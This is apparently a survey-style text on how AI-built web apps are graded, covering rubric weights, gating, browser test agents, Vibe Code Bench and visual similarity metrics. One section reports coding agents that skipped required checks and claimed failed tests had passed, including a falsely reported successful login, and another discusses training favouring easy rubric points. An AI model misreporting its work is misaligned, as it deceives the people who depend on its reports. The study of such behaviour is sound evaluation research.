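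For the village hall, creating a booking and refusing an overlap could both be gates. The double-booking site and the one with the dead button would then score 0, and the ugly site would keep its 0.80, which is close to what the secretary would want. A less strict fix is to record which leaves depend on others. If the overlap check counted only when booking worked, the site with the dead button would fall from 0.70 to 0.50. Starace and colleagues suggest these dependency graphs as future work, since the order of leaves in their trees gives only a rough indication of the dependencies.

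A gate also increases the effect of a grader's mistakes. A false failure loses the credit for one leaf in a weighted mean, but the whole score at a gate. An all-or-nothing rule makes every leaf a gate. Suppose a judge wrongly fails 5% of the leaves that deserve to pass, independently of one another. Under an all-or-nothing rule, a perfect village hall site, with six leaves, would pass 74% of the time. A perfect submission with 38 leaves, the median in PaperBenchX, would pass only 14% of the time. If the leaves had equal weights and the rule required a score above 0.9, as PaperBenchX does, the same submission could lose up to three leaves and would pass 88% of the time.

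A threshold is therefore a sensible way to allow for an imperfect judge, but the same allowance covers the builder's mistakes. Under the 90% rule that Tran and colleagues apply to workflows, one substep in ten may fail, and that one could be the refusal of Ben's booking. Whether a score of exactly 90% passes can also decide a case. A village hall site whose only fault is that bookings vanish on reload scores exactly 0.90, so it would pass a rule of "at least 90%" but fail the PaperBenchX rule, which requires more than 90%.

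Requiring every check to pass works better when the checks make no random errors. ProgramBench, a benchmark Meta released in May 2026, has agents rebuild command-line programs that they can run but not read. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, a revised set of 50 such tasks, keeps the original's deterministic tests, which should give the same verdict every time. Both benchmarks therefore count a task as resolved only if every test passes, and use the fraction of tests passed to measure partial progress.

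### Who sets the weights

Weights can be fixed for all tasks or chosen for each one. *AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed rule for games and web pages. One model scores the code, another scores screenshots and recordings, and the final score is the plain average. A task passes at 60%. A village hall site that scored 9 out of 10 for its code and 3 out of 10 for its behaviour on screen would average 6 and pass. Fixed weights are easy to understand and prevent the author from adjusting them to favour a particular builder, but they treat a booking site and a puzzle game the same way, even when different things matter in each.

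Weights chosen for each task fit it better but are more arbitrary. Starace and colleagues concede that many different versions of their trees would be no less valid. The choice of weights can reverse a ranking. With the weights above, a site that accepts overlapping bookings scores 0.80 and a site with one broken account function scores 0.85. With 50% for accounts and 30% for booking, the scores would be 0.88 and 0.75. Recomputing a ranking under a few reasonable sets of weights takes little work, since the leaf verdicts don't change. A lead that disappears under some of them is weak evidence that one build is better.

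Writing the trees takes the most work, so researchers have tried to get models to do it. In early 2025, Starace and colleagues found that models such as o1 were excellent at summarising papers but could not write reliable rubrics from start to finish, and that reviewing their attempts was also hard work. *AutoSOTA* (2026) describes a system in which a model writes the whole tree. Starting from "replicate this paper", the model splits each requirement into pass-or-fail parts, one level at a time, and stops splitting a branch when its weight falls below a set minimum. With a minimum of 15% of the total, it would divide the village hall's overlap check (20%) further and leave the reload check (10%) as it is. The requirements worth the most points therefore get the most detail, which is efficient if the model has judged the weights well.

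In *WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), people used rubric trees to choose the better of two web pages. They agreed with each other almost as often when using model-written trees (90.0%) as when using human-written ones (92.0%). This suggests that the model-written trees were clear, but it is weak evidence that they were complete. If a tree omits double-booking, two people who follow it can agree perfectly and both be wrong. Omission was the main weakness of the model-written checklists that Kong and colleagues tested.

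### Partial credit as a training reward

A model learns little from a reward that gives every attempt the same score. Wu and colleagues collected 930 results from ten model configurations, and 850 fell short of full reproduction. If full reproduction were the reward, all 850 would get the same score, and 71 of the 93 tasks would give a model nothing to learn from. Their partial scores distinguish a nearly correct simulation from an empty folder. A reward that makes such distinctions is called dense, and Vetto recommends ProgramBench tasks for training partly because their many small tests provide that kind of reward.

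The drawback is that training favors whichever points are easiest to get. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the village hall site, each with a 50% chance of looking good and a 2% chance of refusing overlaps. Both leaves have a weight of 0.20. Almost every group of eight will contain both good-looking and ugly sites, so the model is steadily rewarded for appearance. Only about 15% of the groups will contain even one site that refuses overlaps. In the rest, every attempt scores zero on that leaf, so the model learns nothing from it.

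Weighting requirements by importance doesn't prevent an agent from earning much of its score on easy ones, because the weights ignore difficulty. On PaperBench, o1 scored 43.3% on the easier code requirements, but only 4.5% on execution and nothing on results. A model trained on such a rubric could keep raising its score for a long time by writing more plausible code.

Gating the easy points behind the hard ones removes the incentive, but many builds then score zero again. A compromise is to gate in stages, so that appearance counts only once a member can create a booking, and the last part of the score counts only once the site refuses overlapping bookings. The model then always has some points within reach, but gets none for polishing a site that can't take a booking.

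## How do browser scripts and browser agents test a generated app?

Weights, gates and thresholds all need individual verdicts, and a grader can reach many of them only by using the application. To check that the village hall site refuses overlapping bookings, the grader must open the site, sign up as Anna, book a slot and then, as Ben, try to book the same slot. A browser script, a fixed program that clicks, types and checks a page in a real browser, can do this if its author knows in advance how to find everything on the page. A browser agent can look for the booking form by itself, but it may misread the page or click the wrong thing.

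### How a script finds a button

Many scripts use Playwright, a library that lets a program control a browser. *Are Autonomous Web Agents Good Testers?* (Chevrot, Vernotte and colleagues, 2025) shows a Playwright script for a classified ads site. It opens the home page, waits for the search box, clicks the "Login" link, fills in an email address and password, clicks "Log in" and waits for a link that reads "My account". If one of these elements never appears, the test fails.

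The script finds each element with a selector. The selector for the search box is `input[name="sPattern"]`, which matches the input field named `sPattern` in the code, and the selector for the login link is its visible text, "Login". Both depend on the site developer's choices, so the script has the same weakness as the engineer's `book-slot` test for the village hall.

Companies that test their own software have this problem when a redesign breaks their old scripts and somebody has to repair them. Every generated build is effectively a redesign that the script's author has never seen.

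### Agreeing on anchors in advance

One remedy is to tell the agent building the app which names the script will look for. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) do this in *VISTA*, a benchmark with ten web applications and eight Android applications. The agent receives a picture of every page, a file describing its structure, and a written description in which some elements carry a marker such as `<last-name>`. The agent must put that exact name in the element's `data-testid` attribute, which users never see. A web page typically has four to six such elements. The agent must also list the address of every page and create one account in advance, so that the grader can sign in and go straight to each page.

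Most controls have no anchor. People annotated 8,487 interactive components in the designs, recording where each one belongs and what it should do. For each of these, the grader looks for the matching element in the running application, using its position, its type and any available name. Then it tries the element out by typing into a field, flipping a switch or following a link. Each component gets a score from 0 to 1 for placement ($L$) and another for behaviour ($B$), and the application's joint score is the average of their products:

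$$S = \frac{1}{|J|}\sum_{i \in J} L_i B_i$$

Here $J$ is the set of scored components for which the grader reached a verdict on behaviour. A button that is in the right place but does nothing adds zero.

In autumn 2026, Grok 4.6 had the best joint score on the web, 0.553, and GPT-6 Astra had the best on Android, 0.378. On the web, 13 of the 14 systems scored lower on behaviour than on placement. Guo and colleagues audited web applications built by 12 systems and found that 90.1% of the applications had at least one control that did not respond.

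After a script finds and clicks the right element, it needs a rule for deciding whether the click worked. Guo and colleagues compared two such rules with human judgments of 24 interactions. Checking whether the page's address changed after a link was clicked matched human judgment 50% of the time (kappa -0.20, worse than chance). Many modern sites replace the content without changing the address, and some change the address but show a fallback page. Checking whether the expected content appeared matched human judgment 88% of the time (kappa 0.68). The sample is small, but the gap is large and both rules were tested on the same interactions.

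This method needs a detailed design, and the village hall request doesn't include one. A benchmark could add anchors to the request, for example by requiring the name `book-slot` on the booking button. But each anchor hints to the builder what the grader will check. An anchor called `conflict-message` would practically reveal the need to handle double-booking. Anchors can also make a working feature fail, as when the builder names a surname field `lastName` instead of `last-name`.

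### Restricting the format

Another remedy is to limit what the builder may deliver. *HTMLCure* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this with HTMLBench-400, a benchmark of 400 requests. Each asks for a single HTML file that opens directly in a browser, so there is no server to start. The tests are 6,000 fixed sequences of actions such as clicks, typing, key presses and window resizing, each with a check on the result. They avoid selectors and class names specific to one implementation. For a game, a test can press an arrow key and check whether the picture changes, without relying on the game's code.

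Such a test gives the same verdict every time, but the verdict can be wrong. If the game has a moving background, the picture changes even when the arrow key doesn't work, so the test passes when it should fail. A test that looks for the word "Score" would fail a game that displays "Points".

An interactive page can earn up to 55 of 100 points for the share of tests it passes, weighted by importance, 20 for a vision model's rating of its design, and 25 for automatic checks of rendering, interactivity and code quality. In May 2026 the scores were surprisingly close together. GPT-5.4 scored 49.2, while Qwen3.5-4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, scored 41.7. On MiniAppBench, where an agent works through a checklist on each page, the same two models scored 87.7 and 48.2.

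The interactivity points are even less informative. All 22 models from outside the research group averaged between 0.9 and 1.4 points, out of a maximum average of about 8.5. It seems likelier that the automatic checks often fail to recognise working controls than that all these models build almost equally unresponsive pages, because some of the models score far apart on MiniAppBench.

The weights also affect the order of the leading models. A 27-billion-parameter model that Wu and colleagues trained on repaired pages passed 45.2% of the tests and scored 50.6 overall. In August 2026, several of the same researchers published *WebWorld* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Its model, which is the same size, passed only 43.2% of the tests but scored 52.7, presumably because it passed more of the heavily weighted ones.

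The village hall site would not fit this format. A single file with no server can store bookings only in each visitor's own browser, so Ben would never see that Anna had taken the slot.

### Letting an agent find the button

Vibe Code Bench tried a third approach before choosing browser agents, in which models wrote unit tests and Playwright scripts to fit each finished application, using its code and the plain-language tests. Krishnan reports that the team dropped these unit tests and scripts because a browser agent alone could test the applications thoroughly and often agreed with human testers.

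A browser agent works in a loop. It captures a screenshot of the page, the page's underlying structure, or both, and sends them to a language model with the instructions and a record of its earlier actions. The model chooses the next action and the agent carries it out. The instruction "book the hall for next Saturday from 10:00 to 12:00" contains no selector, so it can stay the same whether the app uses a form, a list of slots or a calendar that members drag across.

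Testing is stricter than most work that people give browser agents. An agent that has to buy a camera may take any route to the checkout, but a tester must perform the steps in order and check the result of each one. Chevrot and colleagues built a testing agent, PinATA, that splits the work between three components. One keeps track of the steps, one operates the page, and one compares the screenshot with the expected result. (This is the tool that Teoh and colleagues later used as a comparison for WebTestPilot.)

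To evaluate PinATA, four professional testers wrote 62 tests that should pass on three established websites. The researchers then altered some of them to produce 51 tests that should fail, by asking for something the site doesn't offer, such as a button to cancel a comment. The results date from April 2025:

| Model operating PinATA | Caught, of the tests that should fail | Wrongly failed, of the tests that should pass |
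|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 43% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 85% | 44% |

The agents rarely overlooked a missing feature, but they failed about half of the tests that should have passed. Some of their correct verdicts were also lucky. With GPT-4o, the agent stopped at a different step from the human tester in 11% of the tests it correctly failed.

PinATA disagreed with the human tester on 26 of the 113 tests, whichever model it used. Chevrot and colleagues found that in 17 of these the agent couldn't operate the page or see all of it. For example, it couldn't open a second tab, it typed a whole city name at once into a field that offers suggestions letter by letter, and its screenshots left out pop-up windows. In four others it misjudged a result, and in five it strayed from the test. Better tools can fix most of these problems, and the models are now old. The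 high catch rates should also be treated with some caution, because a missing button is much easier to notice than a booking that silently overwrites another.

### The Vibe Code Bench pipeline

The pipeline that Tran and colleagues describe tests each application in four stages:

1. The grader starts the application. Every submission has to include a Docker Compose file, which lists the application's parts and how to run them, so that one command starts everything. If the application cannot be reached, all its workflows fail.
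2. For each workflow, the grader opens a fresh browser session with new account names and data, so that nothing left over from one workflow can affect the next.
3. A browser agent performs the substeps and marks each as pass or fail. The agent is the open-source tool Browser Use, and the model behind it was Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose verdicts came closest to those of human testers among four candidates. It may take up to 100 actions per workflow. If it runs out of time or returns no proper result, the workflow fails.
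4. A workflow passes if at least 90% of its substeps pass. The application's score is the share of its workflows that pass, and a model's score is the average over 50 test applications.

The third stage can produce false failures, because a workflow fails when the agent gets lost, even if the application works. The first stage is harsh, but it fairly reflects a user's experience, because nobody can use a site that doesn't start.

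In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 came second with 57.6%, about four points behind GPT-5.3-Codex. The average over all 16 models was 34.2% on applications that needed no outside service and 13.5% on those that had to both send email and take payments through Stripe. Even GPT-5.3-Codex dropped from 71.3% to 29.6%. Most of the difference between strong and weak models came from applications that scored zero, which made up 12.8% of the builds by the top five models and 73.2% of those by the bottom five. Even among the top five, only 8.8% of applications were perfect.

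Tran and colleagues also sorted the failed workflows by cause, leaving out applications that didn't start:

| Cause | Share of failed workflows |
|---|---|
| A feature in the specification is missing | 46.7% |
| Sign-up, login or user roles don't work | 20.4% |
| The application blocks an action that it should allow | 14.8% |
| Something doesn't appear, or the agent can't reach a page | 6.0% |
| The application stores wrong data or handles an operation wrongly | 1.9% |
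| Other | 10.2% |

Double-booking would belong in the 1.9% row. That figure probably understates how often such faults occur. If members can't log in, the agent can't check whether bookings clash. The workflows also avoid having two people act at the same moment, which is when many of these faults appear.

### Regrading an application and rebuilding it

A score can change because the model builds a different application the next time, or because the grader judges the same application differently. Tran and colleagues compared the two effects using six specifications and three models. In one test, each model built every application five times, and the grader tested each build once. In the other, the grader tested one fixed build of each application five times. The table shows average scores with their standard errors, which measure how much an average would vary if the researchers repeated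 the test.

| Model that built the applications | Five new builds | One build, graded five times | Share of variance due to rebuilding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.4% ± 3.5 | 37.6% ± 1.0 | 92.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.6% ± 4.0 | 51.3% ± 1.2 | 92.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47.7% ± 5.0 | 45.7% ± 3.0 | 73.5% |

Rebuilding caused most of the variation, so a developer with a limited budget would learn more from a second build than from a second round of grading. A single build can be misleading, as the Gemini row shows, because the builds that the researchers happened to keep for regrading scored almost twice as high as the average of the new ones. Averaging over the full benchmark's 50 applications reduces this effect, but the four-point gap between GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 is still about one standard error.

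A browser agent can grade consistently and still be wrong. If it can't operate a certain kind of calendar, it will fail a working booking site all five times, with zero variation.

### Models that test their own work

The models that build the applications can also test them in a browser. All 16 models had a browser while they worked and had instructions to test the application before submitting it. Models that used the browser more often per application tended to score higher (r = 0.72, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none). The number of file edits hardly correlated with the score (r = 0.09). GPT-5.2 used the browser 26.4 times per application and scored 53.5%, while GPT-5.2-Codex used it 9.4 times and scored 37.9%.

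Success was associated with testing across 16 models, but this doesn't establish that testing causes success. With so few models, the correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.35 to 0.90. Tran and colleagues found the same correlation after controlling for the time each model spent, so differences in time don't explain it. But stronger models may be better at both building and testing. Three of the weaker models also had no usable vision in the browser, so visiting the page was less useful to them. An experiment that made the same model test more or less often would show whether testing itself improves results.

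Agents' reports about their testing are a poor substitute for counting what they did. In the development records that Guo and colleagues examined, 73.0% of runs skipped the page-by-page review that the instructions required. In 8.3% of runs, the agent claimed that a check had passed after it had failed. One agent building a job board reported a successful login in its closing message, even though its test program had stopped early because a tool was missing.

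### Writing browser code one piece at a time

Zhong, Vaezipoor and colleagues (2026), from the AI app-building service Replit and other institutions, combine scripts and agents in their benchmark *ViBench*. Its grader uses a REPL ("read-eval-print loop"), a session that runs each piece of code as it arrives and shows the result before the next.

On the village hall site, a grader of this kind could first run code that lists every button on the page. If one is labelled "Reserve", it could then write code to click it, read the list of bookings, and compare the times exactly. An ordinary script would need the button's name in advance. An agent that relies on screenshots can find the button, but may misread a small "11:00" as "10:00". But code can do things no user can, such as triggering a button that another element covers, so a careless grader could pass a site that people can't use.

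Zhong and colleagues report that their grader agreed with human experts on 99% of 1,082 test steps. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 produced a fully correct result on the first try in 46% of cases and GPT-5.2 in 42%. No model with downloadable weights exceeded 12%. The tasks include both building applications from scratch and adding features to existing ones. Adding a feature to a stable reference application was easier, but seven of the nine models did worse when extending their own earlier work, which still contained any errors from the first build.

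Newer models score much higher. *Partial Routing* (Arya and Jain, 2026) used ten ViBench applications to test a way of sharing work between expensive and cheap models. GLM 5.2 alone averaged 70.2 out of 100, and GPT-6.1 Sol alone averaged about 93 in a single run. These averages give credit for partly correct applications, so they aren't comparable with the 46%.

### Using code coverage to decide where to look

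All the agents so far follow a written list of steps. *WebCraftBench* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent explore freely and uses code coverage, a standard measure in software testing, to see what the agent has missed. Before the test, a program inserts a counter at every statement of the application's JavaScript code, and the counter goes up each time the browser runs that statement. Code coverage is the share of statements that have run at least once.

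The agent then uses the application like a software tester, for at most 100 steps, without seeing the code or the acceptance criteria. If three actions in a row run no new code, a separate model reads the code that has not run and suggests in plain language what to try next. On the village hall site, it might suggest cancelling a booking. Afterwards, another agent searches the recorded screenshots, page contents and actions to decide whether the application meets each criterion. Separate model judges score appearance and ease of use. The benchmark has 369 real user requests with 5,088 criteria.

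The researchers tried exploration with and without the suggestions on 360 applications that Claude Opus 5 had built. With suggestions, the median share of functions that ran rose from 91.9% to 94.3%, and the number of applications below 90% fell from 139 to 99. The improvement is modest because the agent already explored well without suggestions. The number of applications below 70% fell only from 17 to 15. Most of these had faults that blocked further use, such as an error on the first page.

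When a browser agent's check fails, the fault may be in the application or in the agent, and coverage helps tell which. If the cancellation code never ran, the grader knows that the agent has not tested cancelling. Coverage can't help with code that the builder never wrote. Suppose the site saves every booking without checking for overlaps. One ordinary booking by Anna then runs all the booking code, coverage reaches 100%, and nothing prompts the agent to try booking the same slot as a second user, Ben. The judge would have to decide whether the site prevents double-booking by using a record in which nobody tried it. Liu and colleagues don't show the criteria to the exploring agent, so that they don't limit what it tries, but this means that some criteria may go untested.

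Claude Opus 5 came first on the benchmark overall and in ease of use, GPT-5.6 Sol in appearance, and Kimi K3 in meeting the criteria. The benchmark tests only the part of an application that runs in the browser, so it does not check for faults in a server or database.

### How small errors add up over ten steps

A grader's errors build up over the substeps of a workflow just as they do over the leaves of a rubric. Suppose a browser agent wrongly fails 2% of the substeps that work, independently of one another. If every substep must pass, a perfectly sound ten-step workflow passes with probability

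$$0.98^{10} \approx 0.82,$$

so it fails 18% of the time. If nine out of ten are enough, it also passes when exactly one substep fails wrongly, which can happen in ten ways:

$$0.98^{10} + 10 \times 0.02 \times 0.98^{9} \approx 0.984$$

The false failure rate drops to 1.6%. Krishnan says the team chose the 90% figure to match how often human testers agreed with one another, since people make mistakes too. The browser agent often searched for a feature more persistently than the human testers did.

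The threshold protects only some workflows, however. With nine substeps, one failure leaves 8/9, or 89%, which is below the limit:

| Substeps in a sound workflow | Fails if all must pass | Fails under the 90% rule |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| 9 | 16.6% | 16.6% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 1.6% |
| 11 | 19.9% | 2.0% |

Seven of the ten workflows for the small social network have fewer than ten substeps, so the 90% rule had always required every substep in them to pass. A sound nine-step workflow was therefore about ten times as likely to fail as a sound ten-step one, for reasons unrelated to the application.

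The agent's errors also aren't really independent. If it can't operate the calendar on the village hall site, it can't book as Anna, and the checks after the reload and after Ben's attempt fail as well. Allowing one failure in ten doesn't solve this. The remedy is a better agent, and a February 2026 update to Vibe Code Bench added tools for handling date pickers.

### The regrading of November 2026

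Vals AI, the company that runs Vibe Code Bench, changed its grader on 23 November 2026. According to Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026), the models didn't build anything new. The company took the applications that each model had built for the previous version and graded them again, so any change in a score comes from the grading. It changed four things at once:

| Change | Likely effect on scores |
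|---|---|
| A newer, faster model and a newer version of Browser Use operate the pages | Up, if the agent gets lost less often |
| A second model reviews every failed check against the screenshots, page contents and recorded actions, and the failure counts only if this evidence supports it | Up |
| Reviewers fixed or removed test steps that were impossible or open to more than one reading | Mostly up |
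| Every substep must pass, instead of 90% | Down |

The second judge makes the stricter rule more reasonable. If it corrects four out of five false failures, the 2% false-failure rate per step in the example above drops to 0.4%, and a sound ten-step workflow fails 3.9% of the time instead of 18%. Grading an application also now costs about two dollars, 85% to 90% less than before. In late 2025 Krishnan put the cost at 10 to 20 dollars, often more than building the application.

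Vals AI reports that scores fell across the board because of the new threshold. It doesn't publish any model's old score next to its new one, so the size of the fall is unclear. The effects of the four changes can't be separated either. The other three probably raised scores, so the threshold may have lowered scores by more than the overall fall. Its effect would be easy to calculate, because one set of substep verdicts is enough to score a model under both thresholds.

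Comparing the leaderboard with the results from March doesn't solve the problem, because the two have no model in common:

| | March 2026 | 3 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of substeps needed | 90% | 100% |
| Number of models | 16 | 53 |
| Best score | 61.8% (GPT-5.3-Codex) | 83.5% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| Second-best score | 57.6% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 80.9% (Claude Sonnet 5.5) |
| Median score | 21.8% | 67.4% |

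The models have clearly improved, and if the new grading lowers scores, the improvement is larger than it looks. Muse Ember, a model from Meta, scored 64.0% in December at about five cents per application, compared with almost 12 dollars for GPT-5.3-Codex in March.

As models get better, the grader's mistakes account for a larger share of the remaining failures. If the new grader still wrongly failed 2% of substeps, a flawless model would average only about 82% on ten-step workflows. Claude Fable 5.2 scored slightly higher than that, so the true rate is probably lower. But even a 0.5% rate would lower a flawless model's score by about five points, which is more than the gap between first and fifth place.

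The second judge can change a failure to a pass but not a pass to a failure, so it leaves every false pass in place. It may also add false passes when the recorded evidence doesn't clearly show a real fault. Suppose 80 of 100 workflows really work, and the browser agent wrongly fails five of these and wrongly passes four of the broken ones. The score is 79%, close to the true 80% because the errors almost cancel out. If the second judge then corrects all five false failures, the score rises to 84%, which is further from the true figure even though fewer verdicts are wrong.

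The remaining false passes do the most harm if someone uses the grades for training. Sending a random sample of the passes to the second judge as well would give an estimate of how many are false.

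## How is the appearance of a generated interface graded?

A browser agent can confirm that Anna's booking survives a reload, but a site that passes this check may still be unpleasant or hard to use. For example, the text may be pale grey on white, or a photograph may cover half of the Book button. How to grade appearance depends on whether the builder had a design to copy. If a company gives the builder a picture of the page it wants, the grader can measure how closely the build resembles it. The village hall request came with no picture, so the grader has to judge whether the page looks good in its own right.

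### Comparing two pictures pixel by pixel

Suppose a designer has drawn the hall's calendar page and an agent has built it. The grader takes a screenshot at the same size as the drawing. The simplest measure is the average difference between matching pixels:

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |a_i - b_i|$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the brightness of pixel $i$ in the two pictures, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and $N$ is the number of pixels. Identical pictures give 0.

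Suppose black text covers 10% of the white page, and the agent copies the page perfectly except that everything sits 20 pixels too low. Most of the letters land on white, and most of the places they should occupy are empty. If the old and new letters overlap only by chance, 18% of the pixels differ, so $D$ is 0.18. A blank page differs only where the text should be, so its $D$ is 0.10 and it scores as the better copy. $D$ can also be too low. If the build labels a taken slot "free", only a few hundred pixels out of two million change.

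Structural similarity (SSIM) compares small windows of the two pictures instead of single pixels. As *UICopilot* (2025) describes it, the index takes account of brightness, contrast and structure. For two matching windows $x$ and $y$, the usual formula is

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + c_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + c_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + c_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + c_2)}$$

where $\mu$ is a window's average brightness, $\sigma^2$ is its variance, and $\sigma_{xy}$ is the covariance, which is high when the two windows are light and dark in the same places. The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero. The score for the whole page is the average over all windows, and 1 means that the pages are identical.

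SSIM tolerates a slight overall change in brightness, but it doesn't solve the problem of the shifted page. Windows are typically about 11 pixels wide, so after a shift of 20 pixels each window of text lines up with different letters or none, and the covariance is close to zero. If 70% of the windows are plain white in both pictures, the shifted page scores about 0.7 or slightly less, and so does a blank page. SSIM can also miss colour changes, because graders usually compute it on greyscale copies. If the calendar marks free slots in green and taken ones in a red of the same brightness, a build that swaps the two colours gets a perfect score.

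### Embeddings and text blocks

A third measure compares what the pictures show in general. CLIP is a model trained on millions of images and their captions, and it converts an image into a list of numbers called an embedding, so that images with similar content get similar lists. *MLLM-Based UI2Code Automation Guided by UI Layout Information* (2025) describes the procedure: render both pages, pass each screenshot through CLIP's image encoder, and take the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings $u$ and $v$:

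$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

A shift of 20 pixels should hardly affect this score. However, the version of CLIP used there takes images of only 224 by 224 pixels. Shrinking a screenshot of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels to fit makes 16-pixel letters about 3 pixels tall, too small to read. A good-looking calendar with the wrong opening hours, the wrong prices or placeholder text throughout would therefore score almost as well as a correct one. *Design2Code* (2024) also objects that CLIP similarity covers the overall image but not details such as the text.

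Its remedy is to match the pages piece by piece. The grader extracts the blocks of text from both pages, with their positions and colours, and pairs each block in the design with its most likely counterpart in the build. It then computes several scores:

- Block match rises with the share of blocks that have a partner, so it falls if the build omits blocks or invents new ones.
- Text similarity compares the wording of each pair.
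- Position similarity compares where the blocks are. A simple version subtracts the larger of the horizontal and vertical offsets, as fractions of the page size, from 1. A 20-pixel vertical shift on a page 1,080 pixels tall then gives 0.98.
- Colour similarity uses CIEDE2000, a formula that estimates how different two colours look to people.

These scores correctly handle both the shifted page and the page with the wrong text, and they show which aspect is wrong. However, they depend on correct pairing. *AutoPresent* (2025), which uses the same approach for slides, warns that the grader may pair the title of one slide with a text box on another, which wrongly lowers the scores for text, colour and position. The village hall's calendar could have thirty buttons labelled "Book". A grader that pairs them by wording might match the button for the first of the month with the one for the thirtieth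 and report that both are out of place. Comparing blocks of text also leaves out photographs and icons, so a build without any pictures could lose very few points.

### Asking a model how close the copy is

A model judge with vision can compare images of the original interface and its generated copy and rate how alike they are. In *UI2Code^N* (2025), OpenAI's o4-mini scores each copy from 0 to 100, and a copy counts as accurate if it scores above 80. Such a judge can ignore a harmless shift in layout and still detect wrong prices, but a single score doesn't show which differences lowered it.

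*WebMMU* (2025), a benchmark from ServiceNow, the research institute Mila and several universities, asks for separate scores. Models turn 436 sketches and mock-ups of web pages into code, and GPT-4o rates the results from 1 to 5 on layout, spacing and alignment. For a sample of 100, PhD students and researchers rated the pages too. These are the rank correlations (Spearman's rho) between the judge and the people:

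| Aspect | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|
| Layout | 0.39 |
| Spacing | 0.33 |
| Alignment | 0.46 |
| Overall | 0.43 |

With a correlation of 0.43, the judge's ranking accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in the people's ranking. That could be enough to compare models over hundreds of pages, but it is far too little to decide which of two copies of a page is better. *WebMMU* describes the correlations as moderate and attributes them to the subjectivity of the task. A measure of how well the people agreed with one another would make this explanation more convincing, especially for spacing, which is the least subjective of the three aspects but has the lowest correlation.

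### Scoring one component at a time

He, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Vision2Web*, do report how well people agree, and they give the judge a narrower task. Their benchmark, from March 2026, has 193 website tasks with 918 prototypes, which are pictures of the pages to build. The simplest tasks supply one page in desktop, tablet and phone versions, and the hardest ask for a complete website with a database. A browser agent first brings the site to the page in question, logging in if necessary, and takes a screenshot. The judge, Gemini 3 Pro, then divides the page into functional blocks, such as a header or a booking form, and scores each one against the prototype:

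| Score | Condition, in short |
|---|---|
| 1 | No visible difference in position, size, text, colour or images |
| 0.75 | Less than 2 pixels out of place, or a minor difference in text or colour |
| 0.5 | Roughly in the right place, but noticeably misaligned or with several differences in the text |
| 0.25 | Recognisable, but well out of place or with very different text |
| 0 | Missing or completely misplaced |

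The page's score is the average over its blocks. A page that is 20 pixels too low should get about 0.5, since every block is noticeably misaligned, and a blank page gets 0. The shifted page should score higher than the blank one, but losing half the marks is a heavy penalty for something few visitors would notice. A model also probably can't reliably tell a 1-pixel offset from a 3-pixel one in a screenshot of a whole page.

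The average depends on how the judge divides the page. Suppose the calendar page has a perfect header, form and footer, but the calendar is missing. If the judge counts the calendar as one block, there are four blocks and the page scores 0.75. If the judge splits it into a month selector, a grid and a legend, there are six blocks and the page scores 0.50. The footer also counts as much as the calendar, unless the judge splits one of them.

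He and colleagues checked the judge on 100 prototypes. Its rank correlation with people averaged 0.66, compared with 0.78 between people. Its median was 0.80, so on a typical design the judge ranked the copies about as well as another person would, but it was badly wrong on a minority of designs. This is much better than *WebMMU*'s result, but it doesn't prove that scoring by component is the reason, because the judge is also a newer model and the two benchmarks use different kinds of designs.

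Four different judges also rescored the copies of 567 prototypes. All four ranked the builders in the same order: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two of the judges were also builders, and neither moved its own work up the ranking; Gemini ranked itself last. The absolute scores differed between judges, so a 60 from one judge can't be compared with a 60 from another. *WebCoder*, published in October 2026, uses 66 of the same tasks but has GLM-4.6V as its visual judge, so its visual scores shouldn't be compared with the original ones.

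Making an interface look right and making it work are fairly separate skills for a model. On tasks that ask for a multi-page site without a server, GPT-5 passed 61.4% of the functional checks in early 2026 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 59.0%, but their visual scores were 23.9 and 32.4. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *State-Aware Generation of Deployable Websites from Visual Prototypes and Requirements*, describe an online shop whose product list matches the prototype exactly, but clicking on a product does nothing. Comparing screenshots of that list cannot reveal the fault. *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Code Generation for Complex Interactive Webpages* (2026) found a pronounced gap between appearance and function in all six models it tested.

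### Rating the first screen

Without a prototype, the judge has only the request and the page. *WebGen-Bench* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to rate each generated website's appearance from 1 to 5. The criteria in the prompt include proper rendering, content that fits the request, a harmonious layout and a modern design. In May 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best appearance score, 3.0. DeepSeek-R1 scored 2.5, although it passed slightly more of the functional tests (27.8% against 26.4%). Lu and colleagues call the relationship between the two scores loose, and suggest that it exists because working sites rarely have major rendering problems.

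A coarse score can still be useful as a filter. Lu and colleagues generated websites from 2,000 requests and kept the 600 that scored at least 3 as training examples. The score only had to remove pages that were broken or unrelated to the request, and most people would agree on which pages those are.

The judge bases its rating on the first screen. For the village hall, that may be a sign-in form, which looks much the same on every site. The calendar, the booking window, the message that refuses Ben's overlapping booking and the menu on a phone would all go unrated. *WebViSE* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from October 2026 that supplies website builders with design techniques taken from existing sites. One of its pages, about the World Cup, opens with a picture that changes as the visitor scrolls. The initial screenshot can't show scrolling, hovering, animation or anything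 else that appears after the page loads, so a score based on it would ignore much of what the system is meant to improve.

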